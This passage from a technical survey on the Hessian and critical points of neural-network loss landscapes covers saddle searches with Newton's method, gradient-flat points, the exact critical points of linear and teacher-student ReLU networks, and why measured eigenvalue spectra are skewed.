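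In the two-weight network, Newton's method is strongly attracted to the saddle. From (0.1, 0.1), one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves to about (0.11, 0.11), towards the valley. One Newton step from the same point lands at about (−0.002, −0.002), and a second lands within 0.00000002 of the saddle.

Training methods often add a constant to every Hessian eigenvalue, large enough to make them all positive. Steps then go downhill again, but they become very short along directions of small curvature. A search for critical points needs less damping. At each step, it can try several constants and keep the one that gives the smallest gradient, regardless of the loss.

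For MNIST, Dauphin and colleagues ran 200 searches. Half started from weights saved at random moments in the first 20 passes through the data, with a little noise added, and half from random weights. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks for between 10 and 300 passes and then switched to Newton's method. On both datasets, the points they found lay along a curve on which the fractional index rose with the error, as the random-field theory predicts. The eigenvalue distributions at three sample points shifted left as the error rose.

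The shape of those distributions did not fit the theory, which predicts a semicircle with no peak at zero, whatever the loss at the critical point. Each measured distribution instead had a large peak at zero, which Dauphin and colleagues interpreted as evidence of a plateau around every critical point.

### Where the gradient hides from the Hessian

That peak is a problem for Newton's method, which found it, because the method divides by the eigenvalues. When some of them are zero, H has no inverse. Practical versions use a substitute that ignores the *kernel* of H, the set of directions that H maps to zero. If the gradient is nonzero but lies entirely in the kernel, the Newton step is zero and the search stops before reaching a critical point. Frye and colleagues call such a place a *gradient-flat point*. "Flat" means that the loss has no curvature along the gradient, so it is linear in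 that direction up to second order.

In the random-matrix paper discussed earlier, Pennington and Bahri searched for critical points by minimising ½|∇L|², half the squared length of the gradient. The gradient of this quantity is H∇L, which is zero at every critical point but also wherever ∇L is nonzero and H maps it to zero, so the search can stop at a point that is not critical. Chemists had proposed this method in 1972, and critics had pointed out the flaw by 1981.

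One variable is enough to see the trap. Take

f(x) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x

which is the x-part of a two-variable example in Frye and colleagues. Its slope is x³ − 6x + 9 and its curvature is 3x² − 6. The slope is zero only at x = −3, the global minimum, and positive everywhere to the right of it, so gradient descent with small steps slides down to −3 from any starting point on that side. The curvature is zero at x = ±√2, about ±1.41. At √2 the slope is 9 − 4√2, about 3.34, and it is larger at every nearby point.

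Newton's method started at x = 3 steps to 2.14 and then to 1.37. The curvature there is slightly negative, −0.34, so the next step jumps the wrong way, to 11.2. Practical versions prevent such jumps by accepting a step only if it makes the gradient smaller. The search then slowly approaches √2 and stays there, because any small move away increases the slope. This point is a local minimum of the gradient's length but not a critical point of f.

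A fair test of methods for finding critical points needs a network whose critical points are known. Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019), in *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, used a network with no activation function that compresses 16 input numbers into 4 hidden units and then reconstructs them. Theory shows that, apart from rescalings that leave the computed function unchanged, its critical points are 1 minimum and 2,516 saddles. The researchers ran three search methods 150 times each. Two kinds of Newton search recovered points with the right loss and index, while minimising the gradient's length got stuck in 62.7% of runs.

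Accuracy depended on how small the gradient had to be for a point to count as critical. When the squared length of the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰, the loss and index matched the true values. At looser cutoffs, including the 10⁻⁶ that Pennington and Bahri used, they did not match, and the errors were worst at low loss. Starting the searches from training runs also biased the sample towards critical points at low loss and others that happened to lie near the run, and adding noise only partly corrected this. Drawing starting points evenly over training time, as Dauphin and colleagues did, produced more bias than drawing them evenly over loss values.

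Weights taken straight from a training run, with no search for critical points, gave a curve with the same rising shape. A rising curve therefore does not show that a search has found critical points.

Results were much worse for networks with a nonlinear activation function. In their later paper, Frye and colleagues tested three such networks, each with two hidden layers and a smooth activation function, using a Newton method designed for Hessians with many zero eigenvalues.

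| Network | Data | What the searches did |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, hidden layers of 8 and 16 units | 10,000 MNIST digits at 4 by 4 pixels | Of 100 runs, 14% ended at an approximate critical point, 28% in a gradient-flat region and 58% at neither |
| Classifier, hidden layers of 12 and 8 units | The same digits | About 90% of 60 runs passed through a gradient-flat region, though fewer ended in one |
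| Classifier, hidden layers of 32 and 4 units | 50 digits with shuffled labels | 31 of 50 runs met gradient-flat points, and 33 did not reach a critical point |

On the autoencoder, 99 of the 100 runs at some stage reached a point where at least half the gradient lay in the Hessian's kernel. The size of the gradient was not enough to identify these points. One run stopped at an essentially exact gradient-flat point with a squared gradient norm of 0.00002, below the range of 0.0001 to 50 seen during ordinary training.

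When Frye and colleagues plotted index against loss at the most gradient-flat points of each run, they reproduced the published curve, which is convex and has no minima at high loss. But the approximate critical points that some runs reached all had the loss of a network that ignores its input and always outputs the average of the data, and their index was low but not zero.

Dauphin and colleagues reported no cutoff for the gradient, so readers can't tell whether the points they plotted were critical points or gradient-flat points. Frye and colleagues think they were probably gradient-flat. Frye and colleagues lacked the details to repeat the experiment exactly, but a similar damped Newton method performed poorly in their tests. Their networks were also tiny, but the Hessians of larger networks have more zero eigenvalues, so gradient-flat regions should be more common in them.

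### Curvature lost at the kinks

Even with a perfect search, the measured eigenvalues can be wrong. In a ReLU network, the output bends sharply wherever a unit switches on or off, and automatic differentiation does not account for the bend. Arjevani gives an example with one weight w. Let the loss on an example x be max(0, x − w), where x follows the standard normal distribution. For each x, the loss is linear in w on either side of w = x, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. Automatic differentiation therefore returns zero for every example, and the average is also zero.

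The average loss F(w) is nevertheless curved. Each example contributes a slope of −1 while w is below x and 0 afterwards, so

F′(w) = −P(x > w)

As w increases, fewer examples lie above it and the slope rises towards zero. Differentiating once more gives

F″(w) = (1/√2π) e^(−w²/2)

which is the height of the bell curve at w, about 0.40 at w = 0. More data does not repair the automatic estimate, which remains zero for any number of examples. A direct measurement does find the curvature. With 1,000 examples, about 40 have their kink between w = −0.05 and w = 0.05. Each changes the average slope by 0.001, so the slope rises by about 0.04 over a distance of 0.1, a curvature of 0.4.

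In a full network, the missing curvature at each kink is multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. It therefore belongs to the residual term, the only source of negative eigenvalues, so omitting it affects the index most directly. The omission can be largest where the errors are large. Dauphin and colleagues' curve avoids this problem at least for CIFAR-10, where the networks had smooth tanh units, and Frye and colleagues chose smooth units because critical-point searches make little sense without them. The problem does affect ReLU spectra computed by automatic differentiation if researchers intend them to describe the loss averaged over the whole data distribution.

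### One batch is not enough

A Hessian-vector product over the whole training set requires a pass through all the data, so at scale researchers usually run Lanczos on the Hessian of a single mini-batch. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* that this biases the smallest eigenvalue downward.

The smallest eigenvalue of H is the minimum of vᵀHv over all unit vectors v. Each mini-batch Hessian has its own minimising direction, which suits the quirks of that batch, whereas the full Hessian has to use one direction for all the batches together. Because a minimum of linear functions is concave, Jensen's inequality gives

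average of λ_min(H_batch) ≤ λ_min(average of H_batch)

Suppose there are only two batches, whose Hessians are diagonal with entries (3, −1) and (−1, 3). Each has an eigenvalue of −1, so using either batch alone suggests a direction of descent. Their average has entries (1, 1), so the full loss curves upward in every direction. Using a single batch also biases the largest eigenvalue upward, here to 3 instead of 1.

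Stopping Lanczos early biases the estimate of the smallest eigenvalue upward, because Ritz values never fall outside the true range of eigenvalues. Using a single batch biases it downward, and the two errors need not cancel. Cai and colleagues replace the single batch with a stochastic version of power iteration, which estimates the smallest eigenvalue of the full Hessian. In their language models the estimate was still negative at many checkpoints, so the single-batch bias does not account for all the negative curvature in earlier measurements.

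### How much of the curve survives

A weak form of the relation between index and loss holds up. In small networks, points with lower loss tend to have fewer negative eigenvalues, both along a training run and where searches for critical points stop. Dauphin and colleagues also saw the spectrum shift to the right as the error fell during training, with every algorithm they compared. A simple reason is that the residual term of the Hessian is weighted by the errors, which shrink as the loss falls. This applies whether or not the gradient is zero, and it doesn't require the landscape to resemble a random field.

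The strong form, in which critical points lie close to one curve and high-loss minima are exponentially rare, has no good experimental support in nonlinear networks. Frye and colleagues leave open the possibility that such critical points exist but earlier searches failed to reach them. However, their own searches found one clear exception, a point of index 0 in the classifier with shuffled labels. Its loss was ln 2 (about 0.69), the same as that of a network that gives both classes equal probability on every image.

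The exception is probably less damaging than it looks. Setting every weight to zero in this network gives exactly that loss, and Frye and colleagues had added a penalty on large weights. Because the output is a product of three layers, small weights change the fit to the data only at third order, while the penalty curves upward in every direction. The all-zero network is therefore a true local minimum of the penalised loss, but only because of the penalty. Ordinary training from random starting weights avoided this minimum, and the same network learned to classify 48 to 50 of the 50 images correctly.

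## Networks whose critical points can be worked out exactly

Mathematicians can find critical points analytically for two families of networks. They don't need the random model that Bray and Dean used, or the numerical search that Dauphin and colleagues used, which may have stopped at points that were not critical. The first family is linear networks, which have no activation functions. Under squared loss, all of their critical points that are not global minima are saddles. The second is small ReLU networks trained to imitate another network, and some of their local minima are not global.

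### Linear networks

A *linear network* multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear function between them. With one hidden layer the output is BAx, where A holds the weights into the hidden units and B the weights out of them. Such a network can only compute linear functions, so it has little practical use. Its loss is still non-convex because the weights multiply each other, and the two-weight network is the smallest example.

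In *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) credit Baldi and Hornik (1989) with the first proof that a linear network with one hidden layer has no spurious minima under squared loss. Kawaguchi (2016) extended the result to any depth. Every critical point of such a network's loss is a global minimum or a saddle.

Training on squared loss amounts to bringing the product BA close to a fixed target matrix Q that depends on the data, once the inputs have been rescaled so that they vary equally in all directions:

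L = ½‖BA − Q‖²

The double bars denote the sum of squared entries, without a square root. The *singular value decomposition* writes Q as a sum of patterns, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each pattern maps one input direction v to one output direction u. Its strength σ is called a *singular value*, and the patterns are numbered from strongest to weakest. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, as are the output directions.

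The gradient is zero when

Bᵀ(Q − BA) = 0 and (Q − BA)Aᵀ = 0

so the remaining error Q − BA must have no overlap with anything the hidden units already read or produce. A half-fitted pattern leaves an error along itself and fails this test. If the singular values are positive and all different, the network must fit some patterns exactly and omit the others entirely. A critical point therefore corresponds to a choice of patterns, up to changes in A and B that leave their product alone, and its loss is half the sum of the squared singular values it omits.

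A network with r hidden units can fit at most r patterns. The linear autoencoder that Frye, Wadia and colleagues used to test their search methods had 16 patterns and 4 hidden units, so it had 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517 critical points, one for each way to choose at most 4 of the 16 patterns. Choosing the four strongest gives the global minimum, and the other 2,516 choices give saddles.

### Counting pairs to get the index

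Trager and colleagues prove that the index of a critical point that uses all r hidden units is exactly the number of pairs in which a fitted singular value is smaller than an omitted one. For example, if the bottleneck has two hidden units and the target has singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1, a critical point that fits 4 and 2 has index 1, because the only such pair is the fitted 2 and the omitted 3.

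| Patterns fitted | Pairs in the wrong order (fitted, omitted) | Index | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | none | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | (4, 2), (4, 3) | 2 | 6.5 |
| 2 and 3 | (2, 1), (3, 1) | 2 | 8.5 |
| 2 and 4 | (2, 1), (4, 1), (4, 3) | 3 | 10 |
| 3 and 4 | (3, 1), (3, 2), (4, 1), (4, 2) | 4 | 12.5 |

Each pair contributes a descent direction because the network can gradually swap one pattern for the other. Suppose it fits pattern j and omits a stronger pattern i. Rotate the fitted input and output directions together, by an angle θ, from pattern j towards pattern i. The size of BA stays the same, and only its overlap with Q changes. The loss changes by

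−σⱼ(σᵢ − σⱼ) sin²θ

which is negative exactly when the omitted pattern is the stronger one. Rotating the input and output directions in opposite ways always raises the loss, so each misordered pair gives one negative eigenvalue and no more. The gap σᵢ − σⱼ sets how steep the descent is. If two singular values are nearly equal, the saddle that fits the wrong one is nearly flat in the direction that corrects it.

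In this table the index never falls as the loss rises, much as the random-field theory predicts, although no part of the network is random. But the index does not determine the loss, since two saddles of index 2 have different losses. With more patterns, a saddle with a higher index can even have a lower loss. If the singular values are 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1, fitting patterns 1 and 5 gives index 3 and a loss of 14.5, while fitting patterns 2 and 3 gives index 2 and a loss of 52.5. This happens because the index is the number of misordered pairs, regardless of how much each pair adds to the loss.

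*Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) also derives an exact formula, for any depth, for the largest Hessian eigenvalue at any global minimum. With one hidden layer and the loss above, the formula reduces to the square of the largest singular value of A plus the square of the largest singular value of B. For the two-weight network, this is the a² + b² found earlier.

### What spare width adds

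The table covers only critical points that use every hidden unit. A network can also have critical points where some units are idle, with all their incoming and outgoing weights at zero. In a linear network, each pairing of an idle unit with an omitted pattern forms a copy of the two-weight network at the origin, with σᵢ as its target. The Hessian of that copy has eigenvalues σᵢ and −σᵢ, so each idle unit adds one negative eigenvalue per omitted pattern.

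Shah (2026), in *Sharp Prediction Regret under Information Restriction*, proves a theorem of this kind for a different network with one hidden layer, whose units square their inputs instead of passing them on unchanged. It learns to predict yes-or-no labels that a similar network, with some randomness, has generated from normally distributed inputs. The weights W enter the loss only through the product WWᵀ, and the patterns are the eigenvectors of a matrix T that summarises the labels. Write tᵢ for the eigenvalues of T, p for the number of hidden units and r for the number of patterns fitted. The negative eigenvalues of the Hessian are then exactly

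- −2(tᵢ − tⱼ), for each fitted pattern j and stronger omitted pattern i
- −2tᵢ, repeated p − r times, for each omitted pattern i with tᵢ > 0

The second line comes from spare hidden units. Adding a small amount θ of an omitted pattern to one spare unit, with the rest of the network unchanged, lowers the loss by about tᵢθ². The change is quadratic in θ because the loss depends on WWᵀ, so the pattern enters with strength θ².

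Shah works out the indices for three patterns and two hidden units, and the same formula gives them for wider networks.

| Patterns fitted | Index, 2 units | Index, 3 units | Index, 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| all three | impossible | 0 | 0 |

The row for patterns 1 and 2 describes the global minimum of the two-unit network. Adding a third unit turns this minimum into a saddle without changing the network's function or loss. Further units add more negative eigenvalues, but all of them equal −2t₃, so extra width adds directions of descent without making any of them steeper. The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes to find these directions, and Shah doesn't claim that gradient descent reaches the global minimum from every starting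 point.

### Why linear networks have no bad minima, and when they do

Trager and colleagues also explain, without using curvature, why the saddles are not local minima. If the network at a critical point fits fewer patterns than it has room for and the loss could still improve, there are other weights arbitrarily close to that point that compute exactly the same function but have a non-zero gradient. If the critical point were a local minimum, these nearby weights would have the same loss and so would also be local minima, which would make their gradients zero. The critical point must therefore be a saddle.

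With a smooth convex loss, a deep linear network can have a spurious minimum only where the product of its weight matrices has the highest rank its layer widths allow. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network can represent every matrix of the right shape. A smooth convex loss on the set of all matrices has no spurious minima, so the network has none either.

The matrices that a linear network with a bottleneck can represent form a curved set, and the absence of spurious local minima depends on using squared loss. Trager and colleagues tested this with a single hidden unit and random 3-by-3 targets. Under squared loss, such a problem has three critical points, one of which is a minimum. The researchers then replaced the sum of the nine squared errors with random quadratic functions of the same errors, which are still convex in the network's output. Of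 2,000 trials, 1,403 had more than one local minimum, and some had four.

In linear networks with one hidden layer and squared loss, saddles don't stop training in practice or in theory. Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, prove that for almost every dataset, gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. Part of the proof uses quantities that gradient flow conserves, such as a² − b² in the two-weight network, which stays constant because a² and b² always change at the same rate. These quantities keep the weights bounded, so the flow must converge to some critical point. Chitour and colleagues leave open whether gradient flow also reaches a global minimum with two or more hidden layers, because some saddles there are degenerate and have no negative eigenvalue.

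Linear networks show that a non-convex loss over many weights need not trap gradient descent in bad minima. They also show that the saddle picture can hold without a random landscape. They don't establish whether it still holds with an activation function, and it fails in the simplest such test.

### A network that learns from a teacher

In a *teacher–student* problem, a fixed network called the teacher produces the labels, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Since the student could copy the teacher exactly, the global minimum has zero loss, and any failure is a failure of training. The usual version has d inputs, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The student has k ReLU neurons, whose outputs it adds up:

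L(W) = ½ E[(Σᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x) − Σⱼ max(0, xⱼ))²]

Here wᵢ is the row of weights for neuron i, and E is the average over inputs. The teacher has d neurons, each connected to a single input coordinate with weight 1.

Safran and Shamir (2018) used computer-assisted proofs to show that this problem has spurious minima for 6 to 20 neurons. Arjevani and Field, in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* and two later papers, place these minima in one of several infinite families, which exist for arbitrarily many neurons and inputs. A substantial share of stochastic gradient descent runs from a standard random start end at the kind of minimum Safran and Shamir found.

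At these minima, with k = d, every neuron but one nearly matches a teacher neuron. The remaining neuron is reversed, with a weight on its own input close to −1 instead of 1. Arjevani and Field's *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* gives the weights as power series in 1/√d, and the leading terms explain why the loss stays small despite the reversed neuron.

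The reversed neuron outputs max(0, −x_d) where the teacher has max(0, x_d). The difference is −x_d, a linear function that the other neurons can nearly cancel. Each of them puts a weight of about 2/d on x_d, and about half of them are active for a typical input, so together they add back about (d/2)(2/d)x_d = x_d. Because the number of active neurons is rarely exactly half, a loss of about 1/(2d) would remain, but smaller adjustments reduce it to (½ − 2/π²)/d, or about 0.30/d.

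To lower the loss, the reversed neuron would have to reverse direction completely, and any small step that way raises the loss. Minima with two or three reversed neurons also exist, and to leading order their losses are two and three times as large. If all the neurons are reversed, the loss no longer shrinks as d grows and instead approaches ½ − 1/π, about 0.18. Stochastic gradient descent rarely ends there from a standard random start.

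Relabelling the neurons turns one minimum into others with the same loss. With d inputs, there are d! copies of the global minimum and d × d! copies of the minimum with one reversed neuron, which is d times as many.

In this family, adding inputs and neurons together turns a saddle into a minimum, contrary to the popular argument that more dimensions turn minima into saddles. Arjevani and Field let d take fractional values in their formulas and found that the critical point with one reversed neuron is a saddle when d is below about 5.71 and a minimum above it. This fits Safran and Shamir's minima, which begin at d = 6.

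### Reading eigenvalues off a symmetry

A student with 100 inputs and 100 neurons has 10,000 weights, so its Hessian has 100 million entries. Arjevani and Field find its eigenvalues without a computer search by using symmetry. A small matrix shows how this works:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

Reordering the three coordinates doesn't change this matrix, and this symmetry alone almost determines its eigenvectors. The vector (1, 1, 1) is also unchanged by any reordering, so the matrix must map it to a vector with the same property, which can only be a multiple of (1, 1, 1). It is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is the row sum, 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

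Swapping the first two entries of (1, −1, 0) flips its sign. The matrix must send it to a vector with the same property, and every such vector has the form (c, −c, 0). So (1, −1, 0) is also an eigenvector, and one entry of the product gives its eigenvalue, 5 − 1 = 4. Reordering the entries gives (0, 1, −1), which must have the same eigenvalue. A larger matrix of the same type still has only two distinct eigenvalues. In the thousand-by-thousand case, one belongs to (1, 1, …, 1) and the other repeats 999 times.

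The student's loss has a similar symmetry. Relabelling the inputs and the neurons in the same way changes nothing, and at the global minimum, W = I, it doesn't move the weights either. The Hessian there must respect every such relabelling. Its eigenvectors are themselves d-by-d patterns of weight changes, and Arjevani and Field sort them into seven groups:

- two groups of dimension 1
- three groups of dimension d − 1
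- the antisymmetric matrices whose rows sum to zero, of dimension (d − 1)(d − 2)/2
- the symmetric matrices with a zero diagonal whose rows sum to zero, of dimension d(d − 3)/2

The Hessian has at most seven distinct eigenvalues, however large d is. The last two groups contain nearly all the dimensions, and the eigenvalue for each can be computed from one matrix in the group and one entry of its product with the Hessian. The Hessian can mix groups of the same dimension, so the remaining eigenvalues are those of a 2-by-2 matrix and a 3-by-3 matrix.

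At the minimum with one reversed neuron, relabelling the other d − 1 neurons still leaves the weights unchanged. This symmetry is smaller, but still large enough that the Hessian has at most 12 distinct eigenvalues. Arjevani's 2026 paper uses this kind of partly broken symmetry to develop a more general theory of the Hessian.

### The exact spectrum

For a student with as many neurons as inputs, the eigenvalues at the global minimum are as follows, with the counts for d = 100.

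| Eigenvalue, for large d | At d = 100 | Number out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ − 1/(2π) | 0.09 | 4,950 |
| ¼ | 0.25 | 99 |
| ¼ + 1/(2π) | 0.41 | 4,850 |
| d/(2π) − 0.35 | 15.6 | 1 |
| (d + 1)/4 | 25.3 | 99 |
| d/4 + 0.85 | 25.8 | 1 |

As the network grows, d + 1 of the eigenvalues increase in proportion to d, while the rest stay below one half. Arjevani and Field describe this as the first rigorous proof, for a high-dimensional problem, of the skewed spectrum that Sagun and colleagues and others had measured. The small eigenvalues settle near fixed positive constants instead of zero because this student has no redundant weights. When the output weights are also trainable, d eigenvalues become zero, one for each neuron, because its input and output weights can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the network's function.

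The large-d table is the same at the spurious minimum with one reversed neuron, including the number of eigenvalues in each row. The differences between the two spectra shrink as d grows. At d = 100, the two largest groups of small eigenvalues are about 0.003 lower than at the global minimum. The spectra are so similar that, in this problem, any measure of flatness that uses only the Hessian's eigenvalues fails to distinguish the good minimum from the bad one.

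All Hessian eigenvalues at these minima are positive, so a small change to the teacher's weights that breaks their symmetry moves each minimum slightly but leaves it a minimum. The claim that bad critical points of high-dimensional losses are saddles is therefore false for a network with one ReLU layer, normally distributed inputs and labels it could fit perfectly. The weaker claim that they become saddles once the network is wide enough is better supported.

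### How extra neurons turn minima into saddles

Replacing a neuron with weights w by two neurons with weights w/2 leaves the network's function unchanged, because each new neuron outputs half as much as the original. The gradient is still zero, so a spurious minimum of the smaller network becomes a critical point of the larger one, with the same loss.

Splitting a neuron with weights w into two halves, each with weights w/2, changes the curvature around the critical point. When the halves move apart to w/2 + δ and w/2 − δ, their combined output stays the same for inputs where both are active or both are off. It changes only for inputs near the kink, where w·x is close to zero. There it rises, because the average of a ReLU at two points is never below its value at the midpoint. If the student's output is too low on balance near the kink, spreading the halves lowers the loss.

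The first-order changes in the output cancel along this direction, so the Gauss–Newton term of the Hessian is zero and only the residual term is left. In the original network, the same neuron had to move as a whole, which changed the output over half of all inputs and made the Gauss–Newton term positive. That term outweighed the negative curvature already present in the residual term. Adding the extra neuron makes it possible to move without this positive contribution, so the negative curvature appears in the Hessian.

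Arjevani and Field credit Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) with conditions under which adding one neuron in a carefully chosen way turns a minimum into a saddle. But the larger network also has critical points that the smaller one lacked, and some of them are minima. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) follows two families of critical points as the student grows. The eigenvalues below are the limits for large d.

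| Family | Extra neurons | Smallest eigenvalue | Descent directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons reversed | 0 | 0.091 | 0 |
| All neurons reversed | 1 | −0.0075 | d − 1 |
| One neuron reversed | 0 | 0.091 | 0 |
| One neuron reversed | 1 | 0.0044 | 0 |
| One neuron reversed | 2 | −0.12 or lower | at least d − 2 |

Descent directions appear after adding one neuron in the more symmetric family and two in the less symmetric one. They appear several at a time because the Hessian has repeated eigenvalues. In the more symmetric family, the eigenvalue that crosses zero has multiplicity d − 1, so it produces d − 1 descent directions. For a student with d = 100 inputs and 101 neurons, that is 99 of 10,100 directions, a fractional index of just under 0.01.

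Gradient descent is slow to leave a saddle with an eigenvalue of −0.0075. The sharpness is about d/4, which limits the step size to about 8/d, so each step multiplies the displacement along a descent direction by at most about 1 + 0.06/d. With d = 1,000 inputs, the displacement takes at least about 17,000 steps to grow by a factor of e.

The extra neuron that turns a local minimum into a saddle barely changes the loss there. For the family with all neurons reversed, the loss still tends to ½ − 1/π for large d after that neuron is added. For the family with one reversed neuron, the first extra neuron lowers the leading term by about 10%, and the second, which makes the point a saddle, lowers it by a further 0.02%. No relation between index and loss alone would predict this. The benefit of the added width comes later, when training follows the new descent directions.

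Arjevani and Field point out that minima with two or more reversed neurons appear as d increases, and that two extra neurons may not remove them. Safran and Shamir found no spurious minima with two extra neurons, but their experiments stopped at 20 inputs.

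## Why the spectrum is skewed

The exact spectra in the previous section are skewed even with unlimited data, and the spectra of trained networks show the same skew, but more extreme. An explanation has to account for both the many eigenvalues near zero, which are nearly all of them, and the few that are much larger. Researchers have proposed five explanations, and most account for one of these features better than the other.

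### Counting the outliers

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, trained networks with two hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits and computed every eigenvalue of the Hessian. Most were almost exactly zero, and wider hidden layers produced more of these near-zero eigenvalues.

A smaller experiment used networks with 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 weights, trained to tell which of two round clusters a point in the plane came from. The clusters were centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, and extra weights only added eigenvalues near zero. Squared loss and cross-entropy gave the same pattern.

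Widening the clusters until they overlapped made the two large eigenvalues grow well beyond the variation seen across 5,000 random starts. Part of this growth comes from the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between the two outputs is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to one class. This is 0.25 at even odds but only 0.0099 at 99% confidence. The network cannot be confident about points in the overlap, so those points keep the curvature high.

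A year later, Sagun and colleagues varied the number of classes. They used 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 30 units, and one cluster of points per class. They report that the number of eigenvalues above the visible gap matched the number of classes exactly, but their appendix shows that the count depends on the rule. These are the results for ReLU networks trained by gradient descent:

| Classes | Weights | Outliers above the largest gap | Outliers above the largest ratio | Eigenvalues above 0.003 |
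|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,022 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 4,115 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 4,270 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 4,580 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 5,510 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

With tanh units, the largest-gap rule found 2, 2, 2 and 3 outliers for 2, 5, 10 and 20 classes, respectively. One outlier per class, give or take one, is therefore a good rule of thumb for ReLU classifiers but not for these tanh networks.

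On 1,000 MNIST digits, increasing the number of hidden units from 10 to 70 left the large outlier eigenvalues almost unchanged. Batches of 512 led to larger outliers than batches of 10, but the number of outliers did not change.

According to a summary by Meterez and colleagues, Ghorbani and others (2019) and Papyan (2018 to 2020) used Lanczos methods on larger image classifiers and again found about as many outliers as classes. *Hessian Surgery* (2026), which studies classifiers for CIFAR-10 and other image sets, reports nine outliers and a largest eigenvalue about 62,000 times the size of the bulk eigenvalues.

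The spectra of language models look somewhat different. A language model is a classifier with thousands of classes, one for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Meterez and colleagues studied a 150-million-weight model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps and kept all the vectors, which took about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. This let them resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest.

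In models trained with batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum split at about the 8,192nd eigenvalue. Beyond the split, the eigenvalues declined gradually rather than clustering at zero. The eigenvalue of rank i fell roughly as i^(−0.96) for the Gauss–Newton term and i^(−0.65) for the full Hessian, so an eigenvalue 100 times further down the ranking is about 83 times smaller for the Gauss–Newton term and 20 times smaller for the full Hessian. At a batch size of 1,024 the split disappeared. Meterez and colleagues attribute its disappearance to the optimiser Adam, which rescales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient and can cancel the extra curvature when the gradients contain little noise.

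Spectral estimates for the largest models are much cruder. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights from ten Lanczos steps. The resulting ten Ritz values show how far the spectrum extends but not how many outliers it has.

Their tests on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, also show that outliers can disappear because of how the spectrum is measured. They compared gradients at two nearby settings of the weights instead of differentiating exactly. Outliers appeared when the distance between the settings was from 0.0001 to 0.001. At 0.00001 rounding error swamped the difference between the gradients, and at 0.01 the settings were too far apart. In both cases the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix with no outliers.

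### Too few examples

One explanation for the zeros is that the Gauss–Newton term can have fewer non-zero eigenvalues than the network has parameters. For a single example, this term is JᵀAJ, where J holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, one row per output, and A holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. It therefore has at most as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are outputs. The average over N examples has at most N times that many.

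Cross-entropy lowers this limit slightly. Adding the same number to every output leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so each example contributes a rank of at most the number of classes minus one.

A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 70 units and ten outputs has 60,630 parameters. On a thousand digit images, the Gauss–Newton term has at most 1,000 × 9 = 9,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 51,630 of its eigenvalues, or 85%, are zero.

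Sagun and colleagues give a stronger bound of at most one non-zero eigenvalue per example by treating the probability of the correct class as the network's single output. However, the bound covers only the Gauss–Newton term, and this choice of output moves most of the curvature into the residual term once the network fits its data. For a two-class example where the network assigns probability 0.99 to the correct class, the curvature with respect to the difference between the raw outputs is 0.0099. The Gauss–Newton term contributes 0.0001 of this and the residual term contributes 0.0098.

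Even the weaker bound cannot be the main reason for the bulk because, as Arjevani points out, the bulk remains when examples far outnumber weights, and also in the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, which does not depend on a finite sample.

Language models also have skewed spectra. Meterez and colleagues computed matrix-vector products over 10 million tokens. That many tokens allow about 82 billion non-zero eigenvalues, far more than the model's 168 million weights (including embeddings), so the sample size doesn't force any eigenvalue to be zero. The spectrum still falls steeply. Using ten times as many tokens made no significant difference, even far down the tail. Granziol and Juarev used 30 times as much text on Pythia-160M and also saw little change.

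A severe shortage of examples does affect the ends of the spectrum. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) compares spectra of a 70-million-weight Pythia model computed on 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of its training text. With less text, the largest eigenvalue rose and more of the spectrum became negative. This is the single-mini-batch bias described earlier, on a larger scale.

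### Gradients that cluster by class

The number of outliers suggests a different explanation for them. If the network treats all cat images alike, the derivative vectors for those images should point in roughly the same direction.

Suppose for simplicity that each example has a single derivative vector, and write it as the average for its class plus a deviation. The deviations average to zero within each class, so the cross terms cancel and the Gauss–Newton term splits into

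(average over classes of m mᵀ) + (average over examples of d dᵀ)

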